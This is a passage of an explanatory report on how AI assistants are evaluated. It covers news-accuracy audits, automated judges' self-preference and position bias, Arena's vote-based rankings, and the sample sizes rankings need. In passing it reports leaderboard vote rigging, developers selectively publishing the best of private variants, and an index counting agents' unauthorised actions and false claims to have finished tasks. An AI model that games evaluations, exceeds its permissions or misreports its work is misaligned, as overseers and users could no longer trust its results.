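The broadcasters' interests probably influenced the criteria more than the individual marks. One of the five criteria is whether the assistant attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it hadn't expressed. A false "according to RTVE" damages RTVE's reputation, but a reader who only wants to know what happened may not care much about it. Both priorities are reasonable, but for that reader the accuracy figures are more useful than the overall ranking.

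### How 45% became an error rate

The press release's headline says that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", and DW's article repeated the phrase. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) put 45% directly under a headline about accuracy, although its text correctly gives 20% for factual inaccuracy.

The 45% includes every reply with a significant accuracy issue, so 25% of all replies had a significant issue of another kind but no significant accuracy issue. More than half of the replies said to have "misrepresented" the news therefore had only faults such as a missing link or too little context. Some of these faults do misrepresent the news, as the 219 weather events show, but a correct answer without a link doesn't.

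The 20% also includes misquotations, so it isn't purely a rate of false facts. Without them, the figure is 17%. If minor inaccuracies count, it rises to 48%. A journalist could defend any of these numbers as long as they state what it counts.

Forum AI's May 2026 audit produced a similar headline figure. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers about US elections in the audit "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. The rest of the 90% had only a political lean or a poor source, such as a state-controlled news outlet.

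### Forum AI's experts and judges

Across all subjects in the audit, 43% of Grok's answers had at least one factual error, compared with 41% of Claude's, 25% of Gemini's and about 9% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had the most significant factual inaccuracies in the EBU study a year earlier, but the two tests used different questions, chatbot versions and definitions of an error.

Forum AI describes the 12,542 answers as "expert-judged", which is misleading because AI judges did the marking.

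Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes a process for grading answers to political questions. Staff interviewed experts about what a good answer looks like and turned the interviews into criteria. The experts marked real replies, and the staff revised the criteria until the experts' marks were consistent. The staff then calibrated AI judges on the experts' marks and reasoning. The hardest cases go to a panel of experts and to Forum AI's leadership.

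This is a sensible way to build a judge, but it is hard to tell whether it worked from the one published figure, 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. That agreement gives a kappa of 0.67 if judge and experts each flag 30% of answers, which is about the share with a factual error in the whole audit, but only 0.22 if each flags 10%. The announcement doesn't say whether the 86% refers to accuracy, neutrality, sources or all three together.

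It also doesn't break the figure down by chatbot. The judges disagreed with the experts on 14% of answers, more than the 9% of ChatGPT's answers that they flagged. If the judges missed more errors in ChatGPT's answers than in Claude's, part of ChatGPT's lead would be false. That probably wouldn't explain the whole 32-point gap, but marking errors could easily account for the 2 points between Claude and Grok.

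The announcement doesn't name the model the judges run on, which matters because a judge built on an OpenAI model might favour ChatGPT. It refers readers to a white paper for the full method. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to see the underlying data.

Forum AI's funding is a further reason to want those details. Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded the company, which raised $3 million in a first round led by the investment firm Lerer Hippeau. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Perplexity's venture fund also invested. Perplexity, which wasn't in the audit, competes with all four chatbots that were. Some of the experts are paid, and others own shares in the company.

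None of this shows that anyone adjusted the results. Perplexity gains if its rivals look bad, but that gives Forum AI no obvious reason to put ChatGPT so far ahead. Forum AI has a more general interest in finding that chatbots handle news badly, because it wants to help AI companies improve their models with expert judgment.

### What automated judges get wrong

Automated judges tend to favour their own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

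GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own answers the most, by 2.94 places. It ranked them about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Sol would have finished first or second if it had been the only judge, but the eight judges together placed it fourth.

Hiding the names hardly reduces the bias, because the judges seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, perhaps style. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own work, but not how far each judge is from the truth.

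A strict rubric doesn't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no criteria that software could verify, such as whether a text contained any commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

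*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual advice to pick a judge from another company. That works for testing one assistant, but in a ranking of all the big ones, almost every strong judge is related to one of the assistants being ranked. The next best option is a panel of judges from several companies, which Pombal and colleagues found reduced the bias without eliminating it. They also found much less self-preference when judges scored answers one at a time than when they compared two directly.

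Scoring answers one at a time also avoids position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 judges by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points off and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Qwen was also one of the most consistent judges when it saw the same pair again, so consistent verdicts don't necessarily make a good judge. Testers who need direct comparisons should run each one in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

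The evidence on whether graders favor longer answers is mixed. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, even after allowing for which model wrote it. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. The tasks differed, and longer answers to doctors' questions may have been more complete.

A better test is to change the length of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five judges, padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, as they should. Most also generally preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A tester can check any judge by adding two paragraphs of filler to 50 replies and seeing whether the scores rise.

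### Checking the judge against people

Adding more judges can't correct a mistake that they all make. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of models' behaviour tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, but people's ratings of the same samples didn't. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this kind of shared bias either, so people have to grade some of them.

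Those people should mark replies from the actual test, because a judge that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Among the 21 judges, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came 5th at predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers and 20th on a set of questions with objectively correct answers.

For each assistant, experts can mark a random sample of the replies that the judge flagged as wrong and another of those it passed, without seeing the judge's verdict. The corrected error rate is then:

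(share flagged × share of flagged replies that are really wrong) + (share passed × share of passed replies that are really wrong)

Suppose the judge flags errors in 24% of assistant A's replies and 18% of assistant B's. Experts confirm two-thirds of the flags for A and nine-tenths for B, and they find errors in 5% of the replies it passed for each assistant. The corrected error rates are 19.8% for A and 20.3% for B, so B's six-point lead came entirely from the judge's mistakes. Using the same correction for both assistants would have left most of that false lead.

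With 50 flagged and 50 passed replies for each of four assistants, the experts have 400 replies to mark. At ten minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, or twice as long with double marking. News answers that need hours of checking would take much longer, so the tester may have to sample fewer of them. The tester also needs a new sample whenever the judge or one of the assistants changes version, because the old corrections may no longer apply.

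## What a ranking by users' votes measures

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for AI models, ranks them by the votes of visitors, who ask whatever they like and choose the answer they prefer. It has no answer key, rubric or trained graders. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, and now goes by Arena. When it announced its first funding in 2025, LMArena promised to stay a neutral space for "evaluating and improving AI reliability". Votes can only measure reliability if voters notice false answers.

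### From votes to ratings

A visitor can choose one of the two anonymous answers, call a tie, or mark both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the site reveals the models' names don't count towards the rankings.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of paired contests. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

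P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

If A is 50 points ahead, the exponent is −0.125, 10 to that power is about 0.75, and 1 ÷ 1.75 gives an expected win rate of 57%. A 10-point lead gives 51%, a 100-point lead 64% and a 400-point lead 91%. Leads at the top of a leaderboard can therefore look larger than they are. With a 50-point gap, users would still be expected to prefer the lower-ranked model about 43% of the time.

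Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between ratings have meaning. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Arena fixed its scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, 1,114 points, and any other number would have produced the same order.

The method can also rank models that users have never compared directly. If A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, A should beat C 64% of the time. This assumes that "better" means the same thing in every comparison, which may not be true if users compared A and B mostly on coding and B and C mostly on poetry.

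The formula does not account for whether answers are correct, so a vote for one of two wrong answers counts as much as a vote for one of two correct answers.

### What wins votes

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) used language models to label the differences between the two answers in Arena battles, then measured how strongly each trait was associated with winning. Positive figures mean the answer with more of the trait tended to win.

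| Trait | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Longer | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Correct answers tend to win, so the votes are some evidence of accuracy. But formatting and length are more strongly associated with winning than correctness is, and a language model judged which answers were correct. The negative figures for uncertainty and refusal matter most for a reliability ranking, because an assistant that says "I don't know" avoids a false answer but tends to lose the vote.

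Other voting sites show similar patterns. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people compared models that AI agents had trained, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning.

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them can be sensible. But *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which is harder to defend. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made language models better at grading facts, but didn't significantly improve grading by crowds of ordinary people. Adding a "which answer is more accurate?" button to a voting site may therefore not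 help much.

Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, highlighted an Arena vote about cake pans. The winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer was correct that the round pan holds little more than half as much at equal depth. One example chosen by a competitor can't show how often this happens. The voter could have caught this error with a minute of arithmetic, but checking a claim about tax or medicine takes much longer.

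Users' votes also vary with an answer's tone. Arena had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to treat calm, factual and straightforward answers as neutral. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

### Correcting for style

In August 2024 the research group behind the leaderboard published a correction for some of these effects. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley-Terry calculation, almost as if length were a competitor with its own rating. The chance that A wins then depends on both the gap between the models and the difference in style between their answers. For length, that difference is:

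(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it relative, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS treated headings, bold text and lists in the same way, then normalised all the features so that their effects were comparable.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If LMSYS normalised by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gained the equivalent of about 43 rating points. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

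These effects may vary in size between sites and over time. In *RSI Arena*, lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default on its leaderboard for models with web search, because style affected votes differently there.

LMSYS acknowledged that the correction can't fully separate style from quality. For example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and better, so correcting for length may remove some of the credit the answer deserves. The correction also doesn't address false claims, so a short, plain, false answer still gets full credit if the voter believes it.

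### Private tests and shares of the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) analysed two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, and argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies.

Their best-known finding is that developers could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see the scores and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers collected random battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

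Developers also received very different amounts of data. Every battle gives a model's developer a real user's prompt, and votes show which answers people like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka.

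Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones because users often repeat them word for word, as they did in January 2025 with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024. To measure how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The researchers also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

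| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score for general knowledge fell slightly. The model got better at producing answers that win this kind of comparison, with no sign that its general knowledge had improved.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles. They therefore have a motive to criticise Arena, but anyone with the data can check the counts.

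### The best of 27

Private testing can raise a published score even if all the variants are equally good. A measured rating differs from the true rating by some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. A single variant is as likely to score above its true rating as below it, but when a developer tests ten and publishes only the best score, that score is usually too high.

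If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the expected excess depends only on the number of variants and the standard error:

| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | With a standard error of 10 points | With a standard error of 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

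An extra 20 points adds only about 3 percentage points to a model's expected win rate, but it can move the model above several close rivals. Singh and colleagues entered the same small Cohere model twice under different codenames. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, implying standard errors of about 10, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. A developer who could hide the lower score would still have gained four places.

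When the variants really differ, the developer gains more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, which is a little too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but not a real difference in how much people like the answers. The winning variant may be the most accurate, or it may just have the most agreeable style.

### The Llama 4 case

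In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a model called Maverick immediately ranked second on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because the model they could download didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality".

Arena responded that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expected from developers (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version of Maverick to the site and tightened its rules.

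When Arena later adjusted its ratings for emojis and tone as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. Some of Maverick's appeal therefore probably came from its style. However, this analysis has the same weakness as the original style correction, because cheerful answers might also be better.

This is a more serious case of one product name covering several models. A reader who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded a different model from the one that was ranked.

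### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of *The Leaderboard Illusion* in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Arena objected to a simulation of private testing in which trying many variants raised the best score by 100 points or more. The researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves, so the result didn't describe real Arena data. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. This matches the table above for a standard error of 5 points, and Arena is right that 100 points is far too much to attribute to luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a boost of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

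Arena added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if "better" means that voters like the model more. For someone who wants accurate answers, it is true only if the models voters like more are also more accurate, which would need to be proved.

Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy hadn't made this clear. Even if the rule is open to everyone, it gives the most help to companies that know about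 it and have many variants to test.

The argument over data shares was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the study put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That explains the imbalance, but the models shown more often still had an advantage.

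Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an automated judge, GPT-4o, so the doubled win rate doesn't show what would happen with human voters on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's. Even so, training could raise a model's win rate more with GPT-4o as judge than with human voters, and the experiment can't show whether it did.

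### Rules and customers in late 2026

Arena has changed its rules considerably since then. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing without notice, when Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a July 2025 improvement to its method of weighting battles, which gives less weight to frequent pairings. Since 18 September 2025, a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes.

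Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before a model's full public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This policy directly addresses what happened with Llama 4.

Developers can still test several variants in private, and Arena sends the results only to them, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score. Arena also still shares users' conversations with developers who test unreleased models, so companies that test more get more data. The preliminary tag indicates that a score may be partly due to luck, but it doesn't show whether the developer tried 2 variants or 27.

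Companies on the leaderboard can also be Arena's customers, because Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October, valuing the company at $3.1 billion. Stiftung Warentest also earns money from some of the companies it rates, but it buys their products anonymously and doesn't help to develop them.

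There is no evidence that paying customers get better ratings. Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check much of the calculation, but they can't check the private tests, where favouritism would be easiest to hide.

Arena has also started to measure some kinds of reliability more directly. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly on what happens while they work, such as whether users have to correct them. In the first version of one measure, models earned credit only for fixing a mistake after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

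In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). For someone worried about an agent making false claims about its work, this index is more relevant than the votes, although it is only two months old.

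### How few votes can decide first place

When anyone can vote on a site, people who want to change the result can vote too. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examine how organised voters could raise a chosen model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* concludes that even an impartial, well-meant leaderboard is vulnerable if it relies on Bradley-Terry ratings.

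Arena removes votes from conversations in which someone tries to make a model reveal its name (less than 4% of the total) and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. These filters make rigging harder, but nobody outside Arena can tell how much rigging they catch.

The top place can be fragile even when every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing very few of the most influential votes could change which model came first. If a model wins about half of its 10,000 votes and leads by a tenth of a point, that lead corresponds to about 0.014 percentage points of its win rate, so removing roughly three of its wins would erase it.

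The researchers chose which votes to remove, and losing three at random would almost never matter. Their result shows that "first on Arena" can mean almost nothing when the next model is a point or two behind. It doesn't make the whole table unreliable, since reversing a 100-point gap would take far more deletions. Arena prints a confidence interval beside each rating, and readers should treat models with heavily overlapping intervals as tied.

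### Where votes are the right measure

Votes work well when the tester wants to know what people prefer. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games that AI agents built from the same brief and vote for the better one without knowing which agent made each game. Votes suit this comparison because there is no answer key for which game is more fun. The benchmark also converts its ratings into the expected win rate against an average opponent, which is much easier to understand than a score such as 1,114.

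Arena's prompts are also valuable because real people write them in their own words and new ones arrive every day, which avoids some of the problems of a fixed test. Singh and colleagues themselves say that large-scale testing with users can be valuable if it is done right. But software developers are overrepresented among Arena's visitors, and one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voting is also optional, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, so the results reflect only the visitors who vote. That study assessed the accuracy of Arena answers separately from the votes, using a language model to score the facts.

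A consumer tester could combine the two methods by having experts mark all the answers, then asking readers to vote between pairs of answers that passed, with the assistants' names hidden. The experts' marks would show which assistants get the facts right, and the votes would show whose correct answers people find clearest.

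## How many questions a ranking needs

Suppose two assistants are equally good, and a tester gives both the same five prompts and picks the better reply each time. Each prompt is then a coin toss, with 32 possible sequences of winners. In 12 of them, one assistant or the other wins at least four prompts, so 37.5% of such contests end 4–1 or 5–0. A 5–0 result alone happens 6.25% of the time. Statisticians usually call a result clear only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, and no result on five prompts can meet that standard.

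Five prompts are also often too few to show a real difference. If one assistant gives the better reply to 60% of all prompts, the other still wins 32% of five-prompt contests.

### The margin around a score

Sampling error is the difference between an assistant's score on the questions asked and the score it would get on all questions of that kind. Its typical size is the standard error. For answers marked right or wrong, with a share p right out of n questions, the formula is:

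standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an assistant gets 70% of 40 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40), or about 7.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 56% to 84%. If the tester repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

| Questions | 95% margin at 70% accuracy |
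| --- | --- |
| 15 | 23 points |
| 40 | 14 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points |

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Which? used 40 questions in 2025 and 15 in 2026, but its experts gave marks, so the first two rows don't apply. Press coverage can make average marks look like counts of correct answers. The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026) credited Perplexity with "72% correct answers" in the 2025 test. That number is probably Perplexity's average mark for accuracy, which DIGIT gives as 72%.

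For marks, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation across questions divided by √n. Which? hasn't published that standard deviation, so the calculations below assume it is 20 marks out of 100. That is plausible, because the only mark for a single question that Which? published for Gemini in 2026 was 90, for explaining equity release, while Gemini's average was 68. The margin of error is then about 6 points for 40 questions and 10 for 15.

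A ranking depends on the gaps between scores, and each gap has its own margin of error. Because the assistants were asked the same questions, some of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. If two assistants' marks have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the margin for the gap between them is the same as for a single score, about 6 points in 2025 and 10 in 2026.

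The 2025 scores in Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* range from 71 for Perplexity to 55 for Meta AI. Meta AI trails each of the other five tools by at least 9 points, which is more than the margin of error. Perplexity's 7-point lead over ChatGPT only just exceeds that margin. The top four are within 3 points of one another, so their order would be uncertain even with a spread of only 10 marks.

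None of the 2026 gaps passes the test. The largest is 8 points, between Gemini, at 68, and ChatGPT and Perplexity, both at 60. It would barely pass if the correlation were 0.7. Which? has every mark, so it could replace both assumptions with real figures in a few minutes.

### Google's objection

Google told Which? that 15 queries are "not a representative sample size", which combines two complaints. Sample size determines how much luck affects the score, so even a representative 15, drawn at random from everything British users ask, would give an imprecise result. Representativeness depends on whether the questions resemble the ones people ask, and adding more questions of the wrong sort doesn't improve it. A thousand questions about American tax would give a precise score of little use to British readers.

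Google is right that the test was too small to settle the order of the assistants, although its own Gemini came first. Gemini's accuracy mark of 67%, the best of the five, has a margin of about 10 points under the same assumption, so its true accuracy is probably between 57% and 77%. The overall verdict is more robust than the order, because Which? could still reasonably conclude from that range that the best assistant made too many mistakes.

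The complaint about representativeness is weaker. Which? chose common questions from search trends, on subjects from pensions to mortgages, and Google's statement contains no evidence that its products do better on other money questions. Its products may well do worse on those, since the assistants did best on simple queries and popular searches are probably easier than average.

### Comparing two assistants on the same questions

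*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question, then finding the standard error of those differences.

When answers are marked right or wrong, only the questions that one assistant gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. Suppose assistants A and B answer the same 200 questions. They are both right or both wrong on 160, A alone is right on 25, and B alone is right on 15. A leads by 10 questions, or 5 percentage points. If the assistants were equally good, the 40 questions on which they differ would be like 40 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 25–15 would occur about 15% of the time. A's 5-point lead on 200 questions is therefore not clear evidence that it is better.

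Miller illustrates the danger of counting wins with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two benchmarks out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. But only Galleon's win is clear. That benchmark has 5,000 questions, and the confidence interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. The intervals for Dreadnought's two larger leads both include zero. One of its benchmarks has only 164 questions. The other has 2,500, but they are 250 questions translated into several languages, so they provide less information than 2,500 separate questions would.

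### Choosing the number in advance

A tester should decide how small a gap the ranking needs to detect, then work out how many questions that takes. The calculation also needs a target for power, the chance that the test will clearly show a gap of that size if it exists. Testers often choose 80%. Miller's formula for shared questions is, in simplified form:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. V is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two assistants' scores. When answers are marked right or wrong, V is the share of questions that exactly one assistant gets right, minus the square of the gap.

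If two assistants differ on 20% of questions and the true gap is 5 points, V is 0.20 − 0.05², or 0.1975, and n is about 620. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900 questions. If the assistants answer separate sets of questions, with one at 70% and the other at 65%, each needs about 1,370 questions to show the same 5-point gap.

Ranking more than two assistants takes more questions, because each extra pair is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Six assistants make 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If all six were equally good and the tester applied the 5% standard to every pair, a little over a third of such six-way tests would show at least one false difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so each pair must meet a standard of 0.33%. This replaces 1.96 with 2.94 in the formula and raises the number of questions needed from 620 to about 1,130.

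| Gap to detect | Two assistants that differ on 20% of questions | Two assistants that differ on 40% | Six assistants, each pair differing on 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 150 | 310 | 270 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,250 | 1,130 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,800 | 7,100 |

A tester who only compares five rivals with ChatGPT has five pairs to correct for and needs about 920 questions to detect a 5-point gap. This works only if the tester chooses ChatGPT before seeing the results. If the tester instead waits for the results and compares the top scorer with the other five, the correction still has to cover all 15 pairs, because any assistant could have come top.

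Marking answers to this many questions by hand takes a lot of expert time. If each reply takes ten minutes, six replies to one question take an hour, and 1,130 questions take 1,130 hours. A consumer body with 270 hours can look for 10-point gaps but should not expect to tell close rivals apart.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The figure comes from an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, based on inputs Miller calls fictional but reasonable. The example assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary from one try to the next. With the randomness Miller uses in a later example and one reply per question, detecting the same gap would take about 3,900 questions.

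In that later 198-question example, going from one reply per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The improvement is so large because Miller assumes that many questions are close to coin tosses for the model, whereas the programming models that Zhou and colleagues tested usually got the same result each time they tried a problem. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the replies typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does. A tester needs to run a pilot to find out which pattern fits the assistants in the ranking.

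### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but four questions about the same delayed flight are not, because an assistant that misunderstands the compensation rules may get all four wrong.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 school maths problems and measured how much one model's score varied between sets. The problems were made from templates, in which the names and numbers change but the reasoning stays the same. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set used 100 templates with one problem from each, and 9.2 points when it used ten templates with ten problems from each. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the 100 problems were unrelated, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

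Survey statisticians call the loss of precision the design effect. For groups of m questions it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 when every question in a group gets the same result. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally precise. In Qiu's pilot data ρ was 0.74, so a test with ten versions of each of ten templates has a design effect of 7.7, and its 100 problems give about the same precision as 13 unrelated ones.

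Other groups reduce precision much less. In Qiu's analysis of programming tasks, 40 from two software projects gave an estimate as precise as about 26 chosen at random. The effect varies just as widely in Miller's figures from real tests, where allowing for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages but added only about 10% on another.

In the study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, each assistant gave about 677 replies, but to the same 30 core questions, and about 22 broadcasters asked each one. If ρ were 0.1 for replies to the same question, those 677 replies would give only as much precision as about 214 unrelated ones, even before allowing for differences between newsrooms. ChatGPT's 36% would then have a margin of error of about 6 points, as large as its gap to Perplexity's 30%. Gemini's 76% would still be far outside that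 margin.

The usual remedy is to treat each group as one question by averaging its marks, or to use Miller's formula for clustered standard errors, which has a similar effect. These methods work badly with few groups, because ten templates are a small sample. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage of Qiu's intervals only from 51% to 85%. Using an estimate of ρ from a pilot or an earlier test raised it to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy. Writing 100 questions about 100 different situations is better still.

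### Small tests

The formula for the standard error relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many questions follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that Miller's approach is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulated tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often in smaller tests.

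The failure is most obvious with perfect scores. An assistant that gets 15 out of 15 has a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that it is always right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has a simple formula:

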